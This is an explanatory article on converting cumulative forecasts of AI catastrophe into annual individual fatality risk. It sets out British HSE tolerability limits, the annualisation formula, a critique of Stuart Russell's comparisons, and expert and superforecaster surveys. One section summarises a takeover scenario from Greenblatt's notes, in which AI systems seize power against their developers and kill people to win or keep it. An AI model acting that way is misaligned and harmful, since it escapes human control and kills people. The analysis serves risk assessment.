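# Converting cumulative AI catastrophe probabilities into annual individual fatality risk

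## The two regulatory limits and where they come from

Forecasts of AI catastrophe, an event in which advanced AI systems kill a large part of humanity or all of it, usually give one probability for a long period, such as 5% by 2100. Regulators of dangerous industries instead use the probability that a hazard will kill a particular person in a given year. In Britain, they compare this probability with two limits for the public, one in a million and one in ten thousand. The 5% forecast can't be compared directly with these limits, because it covers more than seventy years and is the probability of a catastrophe rather than of one person's death. To make the comparison, we need to convert the forecast into an annual risk to an individual and understand what the regulators meant their limits to do.

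The forecaster's figure is a cumulative probability, the probability that an event happens at least once within a stated period. The regulator's figure is an individual risk, the probability that a given hazard kills one specified person in one year. If each of a town's 10,000 residents bore an individual risk of one in ten thousand, the hazard would kill an average of one resident a year. At one in a million, it would kill an average of one a century.

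The two limits divide annual individual fatality risk into three bands. Above one in ten thousand, the intolerable limit, regulators treat an activity as unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. Below one in a million, the broadly acceptable limit, they usually require nothing more. In the tolerable band between the limits, society tolerates a risk for the activity's benefits, provided that whoever creates the risk keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The upper limit is higher for workers than for the public, and new nuclear power stations have a stricter benchmark.

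| Individual risk per year | Role in the British framework | Everyday comparison when the regulator set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | The riskiest ordinary jobs, such as work at a coal face |
| 1 in 10,000 | Intolerable limit for the public | Death in a road accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations | None; engineers could achieve and measure it |
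| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable limit, for workers and public | Electrocution at home |

### How the numbers arose

The limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain and in the 1980s also licensed the country's nuclear power stations. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, because the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear regulation. HSE did so in 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. Michael Barnes QC then examined the document at the public inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, and HSE reissued it in 1992, taking his findings into account.

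The choice of the word "tolerable" was deliberate, and new at the time. In HSE's usage, tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of a benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is.

HSE based its limits on the risks that British people already ran, starting with workers, rather than on a theory of how much danger one party may impose on another. It judged that an annual risk of death of around 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of workers ordinarily accepted. Face workers in mines, roofworkers and offshore oil workers faced about that risk. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, faced more. HSE therefore set 1 in 1,000 as the line between what is just tolerable over a large part of a working life and what is unacceptable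 for all but exceptional groups.

Barnes had also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker on a plant. HSE declined to make this a standard because adding temporary staff, or people who never work with radiation, changes the average without making anyone safer. A limit on individual risk avoids this problem.

HSE thought the maximum for the public should clearly be at least ten times lower than for workers, which gives 1 in 10,000. The factor of ten is a judgement, and HSE gives no calculation for it in the passage that sets the limit. The reasoning can be reconstructed from the rest of the document. Workers are paid for bearing the risk, while a plant's neighbours did not choose it, and people demand far lower levels for risks that others impose on them than for those they take on themselves.

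HSE set the public's limit by dividing the workers' limit by ten, which gave one in ten thousand a year. It then wrote that this equalled, "as it happens", the risk of dying on the roads. HSE counted over 5,000 road deaths a year in a country of some 56 million people, or roughly one in ten thousand. Later accounts sometimes describe the limit as the traffic risk, but HSE used that risk only as an illustration. The comparison no longer holds, because Britain's roads have become much safer and the limit has not changed.

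The limit caps the risk to any member of the public from any single large industrial plant, nuclear or not. It does not cap a person's total annual risk of death, so someone who lives between two plants could in principle bear the permitted risk from each.

The lower limit, one in a million per year, is the point at which it stops being reasonable to spend money on further improvement. HSE set it where the added risk is very small compared with the ordinary risks of life. At the time, a British man of 20 had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year. An added risk of one in a million raises that chance by about 0.1%, while one in ten thousand would raise it by 11%. HSE compared the limit to the risk of electrocution at home, which killed about 40 people a year, or somewhat fewer than one in a million. It granted that such a risk is "not altogether negligible" but held that it does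 not worry people or change how they behave, provided there is some benefit to gain and proper precautions stay in place.

Barnes proposed the stricter limit for nuclear stations: a maximum risk of 1 in 100,000 to any member of the public from a plant such as Hinkley Point C. HSE refused to lower the limit for industry as a whole but adopted his figure for new nuclear stations, reasoning that they could broadly achieve it and that assessors could measure it. The nuclear limit is thus based on what is technically achievable, while the other limits are based on the risks people tolerate. HSE expected most people living near a modern station to face a risk at or near 1 in 1 million, with a handful slightly above 1 in 100,000.

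All this rests on comparing different kinds of death, as HSE pointed out. Radiation mostly kills by causing cancer decades later, but the comparison counts such a death the same as an immediate one in a road accident. People can also view the same chance of dying differently, depending on how much they dread the cause and whether they had a choice. HSE therefore described its figures as unavoidably broad estimates, and held that the people who bear a risk, as well as experts, should make the final judgement on whether it is tolerable.

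### The restatement of 2001

Thirteen years after the first version, HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme from nuclear power to every hazard under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, Britain's main health and safety statute. It also explained the bands more clearly by separating three principles that regulators use. The equity principle gives every person a right to a certain level of protection, whatever the burden on others. The utility principle weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents. The technology principle demands the best available controls regardless of circumstances. Each principle is inadequate alone. Utility sets no upper limit on the risk one person may have to bear, and a pure technology rule would require a furniture maker to keep his workshop as clean as a medicines factory. In HSE's combined scheme, equity governs above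 the upper limit, utility predominates below it, and good technical practice counts throughout.

HSE again set the public's limit at a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 limit for workers, but now applied it to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". The phrase presupposes an activity that society as a whole has reason to want, such as generating electricity, and a minority who bear its danger without having chosen to.

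HSE justified the lower limit somewhat differently than before. A person's background risk of dying, averaged over a lifetime, is about one in a hundred per year, so an added risk of one in a million per year increases it by about one ten-thousandth of its value. Many activities that carry such a small risk also reduce other risks. Electricity, for example, kills a few people every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines.

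HSE was less sure of the upper limit than of the lower one, writing that it had no criterion for individual risk at the upper boundary as widely applicable as one in a million is at the lower. Society may refuse an activity even when the risk to each person is small, because the danger falls on children or the elderly, or because one accident could kill many people at once, a case for which regulators have separate limits. HSE also wrote that the upper limits "rarely bite", because it had set them for the activities that are hardest to control and most industries do far better. In 1999/2000, the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 21,000 in construction, and lower than 1 in 380,000 in services, compared with a workers' limit of 1 in 1,000.

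The lower limit does not settle every case either. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, which is within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action because some of the deaths were in rented homes whose landlords had skipped cheap safety checks. The population average had obscured the much greater risk to a group of tenants, and the public was angry about the cause.

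The figures vary with the cost of avoiding the danger, as planning advice shows. When a developer wants to build houses near an existing chemical plant, HSE in most cases advises against any significant development if the risk to a hypothetical resident exceeds ten in a million a year, a tenth of the intolerable limit. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs much less than rebuilding a plant. HSE intended all of these figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense, not as rigid benchmarks.

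### Why a tolerable risk still has to fall

A plant that poses a risk of one in 50,000 a year to its neighbours is inside the tolerable band, but its operator may still have to reduce the risk. The 1974 Act obliges employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators treat as the same test as ALARP. Under *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an operator has to adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so a measure is still required if its burden only slightly outweighs its benefit.

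The law sets no fixed ratio at which cost becomes grossly disproportionate to benefit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now regulates Britain's nuclear sites, and its guidance for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, was reissued in October 2025. The guidance cites John Locke, a former head of HSE, who suggested at the Sizewell inquiry that the cost of protecting the public might be about twice the benefit where the risk is low and around ten times where it is higher.

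Suppose 1,000 people near a plant each face a risk of death of 2 in 100,000 a year, and a new safety system would halve it for the plant's remaining thirty years. The system would prevent 0.3 deaths on average (1,000 people × 1 in 100,000 × 30 years). HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its guidance for chemical sites, which it has since withdrawn. At that value, the benefit is worth about £500,000. The operator would have to install the system if it costs up to about £1 million under Locke's factor of two, or up to about £5 million under his factor of ten. ONR holds every operator to the same standard, regardless of whether it can afford the system. ONR also doesn't let such a calculation decide a case alone. Its inspectors first ask what more the operator could do and why it has not done so.

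In principle, the legal duty and the three bands are independent. An operator may have done everything reasonably practicable and still run a plant whose risk is unacceptable. ONR explains that such a plant gets the highest level of regulatory attention even though its operator has obeyed the law. An operator may also breach its duty by leaving a cheap and obvious improvement undone when the risk is already under one in a million, although an inspector is unlikely to pursue it. The broadly acceptable limit therefore marks the level below which a regulator stops devoting its own effort to a risk, but it doesn't permit anyone to create a risk of that size without some benefit to justify it.

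### The limits in 2026

Both numbers remain in use. The October 2025 guidance uses the same three regions, and ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) repeats the 2001 figures. This is a draft of the main document that inspectors use to judge nuclear sites. For an individual's risk of death from radiation accidents, on or off the site, it sets 1 in 10,000 a year as the "basic safety level" and one in a million a year as the "regulatory focus level". The second name would replace the existing edition's "basic safety objective", which operators could read as a target. ONR (2026) explained in its consultation paper that it wants the figure to mark where inspectors should focus.

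Two instructions in the draft matter to anyone applying the limits to another hazard. First, ONR wants assessors to compare the limits with a realistic or best estimate of the risk. HSE based the original figures on actual industrial experience, so comparing them with a deliberately pessimistic estimate would be unfair. Second, when a plant's risk rises temporarily, such as during unusual repairs, the operator may not justify it solely by averaging the risk over a longer period.

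The revision is part of a political argument about nuclear costs. In November 2025 a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton recommended, in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), that the government, not individual regulators, should define the national standard for tolerable risk. The UK government replied in March, in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), that the nuclear sector's reading of the framework had become too cautious. It gave the example of a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. Ministers promised an expert panel to define the terms for nuclear use by June 2026, and a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate". They expressly excluded the framework itself from the review.

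ONR's draft raises that dose figure fivefold, to 0.1 millisieverts. All the revised values ONR lists concern doses of this kind, and the two limits on an individual's risk of death stay the same. The consultation on the draft ran from 27 July to 18 September 2026, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December as the expected date of the final version. No final edition had appeared by early December 2026, and inspectors continue to work from the 2014 edition. The government has moved more slowly. At the end of September, Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress had found key clarifications on risk definitions more than 90 days late. ONR intends to update its risk framework once it has the panel's findings, so a further revision may follow this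 one.

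## The formula that turns a cumulative probability into a yearly one

Annualising a forecast means turning its cumulative probability into a yearly one. The formula is short and assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the catastrophe, if it happens, is certain to kill the person in question.

### Deriving the formula

The calculation is easier if it starts from the chance of surviving. If a hazard has a 1% chance of killing someone each year, that person has a 99% chance of surviving the first year. The chance of surviving two years is 99% of 99%, or 98.01%. The chance of surviving thirty years is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%, so the cumulative probability of death is about 26%. Adding up thirty risks of 1% would give 30%, which is too high because it assumes the person is certain to be alive at the start of every year.

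Let P be the cumulative probability, p the yearly probability, and T the number of years in the horizon, the period that the forecast covers. The chance of surviving the whole horizon is then

1 − P = (1 − p)^T

and solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

For the forecast of 5% by 2100, T is about 74. The 74th root of 0.95 is about 0.99931, so the yearly probability is 0.069%, or roughly 1 in 1,400. That is about seven times the intolerable limit and nearly 700 times the broadly acceptable one.

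Health economists use the same conversion because patient studies often report a probability over several years, while economic models usually advance one year at a time. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, which models blood clots after hip and knee replacements in England, converts two-year probabilities of long-term complications into one-year probabilities. It uses the hazard rate, which is the yearly rate at which an event occurs among people who have not yet had it.

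The hazard rate treats danger as continuous instead of as one draw per year. Divide each year into n short intervals, each with a risk of r/n. The chance of surviving T years is (1 − r/n)^(nT), which approaches e^(−rT) as the intervals get shorter. Setting this equal to 1 − P and taking natural logarithms gives

r = −ln(1 − P)/T

and the probability of the event within one year is then p = 1 − e^(−r). *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a protocol for a Belgian study of delayed cancer care, gives both equations and specifies that the rate is constant. Substituting one into the other produces the root formula again, so the two routes always agree on p. The rate r is itself slightly higher than p, but at the level of the regulatory limits the difference is far too small to matter.

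The equations are this simple because there are only two states, before the event and after it. With four or more states, as when a disease has several stages, the algebra can become extremely complicated (Jones, Epstein and García-Mochón, 2017, *A Procedure for Deriving Formulas to Convert Transition Rates to Probabilities*).

### Dividing by the number of years

Many people would simply divide the forecast by the number of years, P/T. This works well for small forecasts and badly for large ones.

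| Forecast | Shortcut, P/T | Exact yearly probability | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% over 74 years | 0.068% | 0.069% | 0.069% |
| 10% over 100 years | 0.100% | 0.105% | 0.105% |
| 50% over 30 years | 1.67% | 2.28% | 2.31% |
| 90% over 30 years | 3.00% | 7.39% | 7.68% |

The size of the error depends on P and hardly at all on the horizon. The logarithm in the hazard rate expands to P + P²/2 + P³/3 + …, and the shortcut keeps only the first term. For a small forecast, the exact figure exceeds the shortcut's by a proportion of about P/2, which is 5% for a forecast of 10%. For a forecast of 50%, it is 37% higher. Over thirty years, the shortcut converts that 50% forecast to 1.67% a year, which compounds to a cumulative probability of only 39.6%.

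A 50% chance within thirty years means that the median time to the event is thirty years. Medical researchers often have a median to work from. *Transarterial radioembolization vs transarterial chemoembolization with drug-eluting beads for treating hepatocellular carcinoma*, a Japanese study of liver cancer treatments, calculates its probabilities as 1 − 0.5^(length of cycle/median time). A one-year cycle and a thirty-year median give the same 2.28%.

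The shortcut gives the average chance, as seen from today, that the event happens in any particular year of the horizon. In the 50% example, this chance averages 1.67%, but it drops from 2.28% in the first year to 1.17% in the thirtieth because the event may well have happened before then. But someone alive at the start of the thirtieth year still faces a risk of 2.28% in that year. HSE's limits apply to that risk, so the exact formula gives the right figure to compare with them.

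### What the two assumptions do

The forecast includes neither assumption. Someone who gives a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2100 hasn't said that 2030 is as dangerous as 2090, and may believe the risk differs between those years.

In medicine, researchers can check the assumption of a constant rate against data. The liver cancer study assumes that survival curves from earlier trials are close to exponential, the shape a constant rate produces, and the curves show how well that fits. Modellers can drop the assumption where the risk is known to change, as in the English study of blood clots, which uses death rates by age. AI catastrophe has no survival curve to check. Freitas Groff (2023), who collected precedents for judging the risk from AI, thinks a yearly probability is appropriate for many risks, including extinction by asteroid and a major AI-related disaster, but not for all. A danger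 that comes from building one particular machine for the first time is harder to describe with a constant yearly rate than an asteroid strike, which is about as likely next year as in any other year.

Even if the hazard rate changes over time, −ln(1 − P)/T is exactly its average over the horizon. The risk in most years may be well above or below that average, so some years can exceed an annual limit even when the average is below it.

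The assumption of certain death is easier to relax. If the event would kill only some people, p has to be multiplied by a given person's chance of being killed in it. Suppose the forecast of 5% by 2100 refers to a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, at random. The yearly probability of the catastrophe is still 0.069%, but the individual risk is 0.0069%, or about 1 in 14,000. This is below the intolerable limit, whereas the same forecast for extinction gives a risk about seven times the limit.

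### The forecasts that just reach each limit

The formula can also be reversed to find the largest cumulative probability that stays within a regulatory limit, by setting p at that limit and calculating P = 1 − (1 − p)^T. The table assumes that a catastrophe would certainly kill the individual, and it measures T from the end of 2026.

| Horizon | Cumulative probability at the intolerable limit (1 in 10,000 a year) | Cumulative probability at the broadly acceptable limit (1 in a million a year) |
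|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.10% | 0.0010% |
| 24 years (to 2050) | 0.24% | 0.0024% |
| 74 years (to 2100) | 0.74% | 0.0074% |
| 100 years | 1.0% | 0.010% |

All these probabilities are small enough for the shortcut to work, so they nearly equal the yearly limit multiplied by the number of years. They are also probably much lower than most people would guess. A forecast of a 1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 1.4 times the intolerable limit, though someone who makes it may think of themselves as an optimist. A forecast of 0.1% by 2100 falls in the tolerable band. To be broadly acceptable, the chance of extinction by 2100 would have to be below about 1 in 14,000.

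The figures in public debate are far higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes much more for an AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe is extinction, a 10% chance over a decade gives an annual risk about 105 times the intolerable limit of one in ten thousand. Over a century, the annual risk is still about ten times the limit. A 10% forecast would fall to the limit only if its horizon were over 1,000 years.

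The philosopher Toby Ord told the podcast Clearer Thinking that his best guess for the risk of human extinction from all natural causes, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, is about 1 in 10,000 per century. He reasons that humanity has already lasted some 2,000 centuries and that a typical species lasts about 10,000 centuries. His estimate works out to about one in a million per year, which is as low as the broadly acceptable limit.

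### Stuart Russell's comparison

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has repeatedly compared forecasts of extinction with a safety limit. His figures show how such comparisons can go wrong when one number is yearly and the other is not.

In late 2025 he argued that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In an interview with Damian Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

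Russell attached "per year" to the meltdown but not to extinction. He was more explicit in pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the level people would accept as reasonable was closer to "1 in 100 million per year". His limit is therefore yearly, but the forecasts he compares it with have no time horizon, at least as Whitworth reports them: 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, 20% from Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google.

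Amodei's 25% has to be converted to a yearly risk before it is divided by one in 100 million. His figure comes with no dates, but if we arbitrarily assume it covers thirty years, the formula gives 0.95% a year and a ratio of about 950,000. Dividing the unconverted 25% gives 25 million, which exaggerates the ratio 26-fold because it treats the whole 25% as the risk of a single year.

The range Russell gave Whitworth seems more likely to be based on a yearly figure. A 10% forecast is about 100,000 times his limit of one in 100 million if it covers a century, and about a million times the limit if it covers a decade. Whitworth doesn't report how Russell got the range, so the match may be a coincidence.

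Russell seems to have skipped the conversion in Munich in January 2026. According to Koch's account of the session in *Germansplaining*, Russell contrasted an acceptable extinction risk of one in 100 million with the roughly one in ten that some chief executives acknowledge, and said that we are off by a factor of ten million. That factor is 10% divided directly by one in 100 million, which is correct only if the chief executives meant 10% in a single year. If they meant 10% over thirty years, the factor is about 350,000.

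The slip doesn't change Russell's conclusion, because a risk is unacceptable whether it is 350,000 or ten million times too high. It would matter with smaller forecasts and HSE's looser limits. For example, a 0.5% chance of extinction by 2100 appears to be 50 times over the intolerable limit if it is compared directly with one in ten thousand a year. Converted to a yearly risk, it is about 0.007%, which is inside the tolerable band.

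Most of Russell's ratio comes from his choice of limit. At 0.95% a year, the 25% forecast is about 95 times HSE's intolerable limit and nearly a million times Russell's, which is 10,000 times stricter. Russell's limit began as a cap on the chance of a meltdown, while HSE's caps one person's chance of death. For extinction these two chances are the same, because the event kills everyone.

Demanding a lower probability for human extinction than for a meltdown is reasonable, but Russell has not settled on how much lower. He told Whitworth that the acceptable risk of a meltdown was one in ten million a year, and in Koch's account he used one in a million. His figure for extinction stayed at one in 100 million, so the gap grew from a factor of ten to a factor of a hundred. In his testimony he used a different standard, saying that the risk from AI should be comparable to or better than the background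 risk from "asteroids and so on". If that means all natural causes, the limit would be one in a million a year by Ord's estimate, a hundred times higher than Russell's own figure.

NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that, at a summit in New Delhi, Russell asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), published on 29 January, he said that the acceptable level for human extinction would probably be "zero". Any forecast above zero would fail that standard over any time period, so annualising it would serve no purpose.

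## The forecasts that go in and the deaths they count

Besides extinction, most published forecasts of AI catastrophe include outcomes that many people, or even everyone, would survive. Before comparing a forecast with the limits, we need to know which outcomes it includes and how deadly each would be.

### Weighting outcomes by their deaths

Suppose AI could lead to several different outcomes, only one of which can happen. Call the yearly probability of the first outcome p₁ and the chance that a given person dies in it s₁, and so on for the others. The person's individual risk is then

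individual risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

If an event kills people at random, the severity multiplier s is the share of the population that dies. For extinction, s is 1. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defines a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, so s is at least 0.1. It could be much higher, because the definition also covers events that kill 60% or 90%.

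Loss of control over AI does not by itself determine a multiplier. Humanity could lose all power over its future without anyone dying, or AI systems could kill most people while taking over. If nobody dies, the outcome adds zero to individual fatality risk. That doesn't make it tolerable, because a limit on the risk of death doesn't measure the harm of losing power over the future.

A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI ends in disaster, but people count different outcomes as disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Suppose three people each have a p(doom) of 20% by 2100. The first means extinction, which gives an individual a risk of death of about 1 in 330 a year. The second puts 5% on extinction and 15% on a loss of control without deaths,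 which gives about 1 in 1,400. The third means only a loss of control without deaths, which gives zero. Nobody can tell which of these risks applies until the three people split their forecasts by outcome.

Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could also describe any of these outcomes. Converting his figure therefore requires assumptions about both severity and dates.

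Ryan Greenblatt has tried to supply the missing multiplier for one outcome. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he supposes that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power, and asks how many people would die. He considers three causes:

- The systems might expand industry until the Earth was uninhabitable. He gives this a 15% chance of causing extinction and expects it to kill about 30% of people on average.
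- They might actively want to kill people, which he thinks unlikely. It adds about 4% to the chance of extinction.
- They might kill people in order to win or keep power. If industry has not already caused extinction, he expects this to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

Together these give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so on average around half of everyone now alive would die. A 20% forecast for AI takeover by 2100 would then mean an individual risk of about 1 in 660 a year, with about half of that risk coming from cases short of extinction.

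Greenblatt expects survivors mainly because keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources such systems could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough. A reader who commented on the notes put no more than 10–15% on the systems having even that slight preference, which would push the multiplier towards 0.9. Greenblatt calls his own notes low-effort and very speculative. Still, the gap between 0.5 and 0.9 is less than a factor of two, much smaller than the disagreements about whether a takeover will happen.

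Small disasters hardly affect the result, even when they are very likely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median AI expert gave a 62% chance that AI would by 2050 cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. An event that killed 50 of the world's eight billion people would add about 1 in 4 billion to the average person's yearly risk, averaged over the years to 2050.

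*Prioritizing risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, and the published percentages don't separate these outcomes. A 10% chance of exactly a million deaths would give each person a risk of about 1 in 380,000 a year, inside the tolerable band, while the same chance of a purely financial loss would give no risk of death.

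### Forecasts that mix extinction with other outcomes

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives one of the best-known estimates, a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with humanity's) over the next hundred years. If the risk is the same every year, this is about 1 in 950 a year.

That figure equals an individual's risk of death only if the catastrophe kills everyone. Rose Hadshar, who compared estimates of AI risk in a summary co-written with FRI, notes that Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". A permanent loss of control could meet this definition with most people still alive. Even so, the individual risk implied by the forecast stays above the intolerable limit unless the average person's chance of dying in the catastrophe is below about one in ten.

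*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey with many more participants. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts invited everyone it could contact who had published at any of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 researchers took part. AI Impacts randomly assigned each of them one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

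| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no period given | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no period given | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

We can annualise only the last question, because the others have no time horizon. Its median answer converts to about 1 in 1,950 a year, again assuming that disempowerment is as deadly as extinction. Greenblatt's multiplier of a half would give about 1 in 3,900. If the average person had only a one in five chance of dying in such a catastrophe, the risk would be close to the intolerable limit.

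The mean of 14.4% converts to about 1 in 640 a year. This is three times the risk from the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The median better represents a typical respondent, but neither figure is obviously the "best estimate" that nuclear inspectors would want to compare with a limit.

The answers also don't fit together well. Losing control of AI is just one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high as those asked the broader question. Adding a hundred-year limit left the median unchanged, either because respondents expect any disaster to come within a century or because they paid little attention to the period. These answers are too rough to justify a conversion to three significant figures.

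Only 15% of those invited took the survey, and critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* offers evidence against a large bias. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. Campaigners are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the subject.

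*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models from 33 developers, when asked the same question, typically answered about 10%. We can't annualise that answer either, because the question has no time horizon. It is also hard to count as independent evidence, because such models learn from text that includes people's published estimates.

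### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided several of these problems. It defined outcomes by number of deaths, set dates for them, and gave its 169 participants several months, from June to October 2022, to forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources. Some participants were specialists in these fields, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term geopolitical and economic questions. Over four stages, they revised their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons, and FRI gave prizes for good explanations.

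One of FRI's questions was whether AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2100. The median superforecaster gave this a 0.38% chance and the median AI expert 3%. Over the 78 years from 2022, the superforecasters' figure converts to an annual risk of about 1 in 20,500 and the experts' to about 1 in 2,600. The first falls within the tolerable band, while the second is nearly four times the intolerable limit.

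The other question concerned a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Here the medians by 2100 were 2.13% and 12%. These figures include nearly all of the extinction risk, so we have to subtract it before adding the remaining deaths:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe without extinction | 1.75% | 9% |
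| The same, multiplied by 0.1 | 0.175% | 0.9% |
| Chance that a given person dies | 0.555% | 3.9% |
| Individual risk per year | 7 in 100,000 | 5 in 10,000 |

The subtraction is approximate, since the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. It also assumes that a catastrophe short of extinction kills only 10% of people, the minimum to qualify. This hardly matters for the experts, because their extinction forecast alone exceeds the intolerable limit. The superforecasters' result is much closer to the limit. If such a catastrophe killed about 23% of people on average, their forecasts would reach 1 in 10,000 a year. If it killed half, the risk would be about 1 in 6,200. Which band their risk falls in therefore depends on a death toll that neither question asked them to estimate.

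FRI could not pay people for accuracy about 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored best. The top fifth of scorers in each group saw less danger, with a median probability of extinction by 2100 of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. These convert to about 1 in 89,000 and 1 in 32,000 a year, so even the figure for these experts falls within the tolerable band.

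I would not put much weight on that result.

 

The top fifth contained only five AI experts, and people with good reciprocal scores may not be accurate about distant events. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that quotes the full report. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a major danger. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

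Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views through discussion in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would therefore produce a number that few participants believed. The paper also found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

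### How the tournament's AI forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2100, but the Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the institute, reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so.

| Outcome that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
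|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

FRI's wider results give little reason to trust the experts' 3% for extinction over the superforecasters' 0.38%. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions, including those on climate technology and weapons. Participants' short-run accuracy also had no significant correlation with their views on long-run risk.

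Faster progress may also matter less to a forecast for 2100 than it seems. In a smaller study in 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Both groups already thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. Yet the concerned group's final median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. They disagreed much more about what powerful AI would do and how well society would respond than about whether it would exist.

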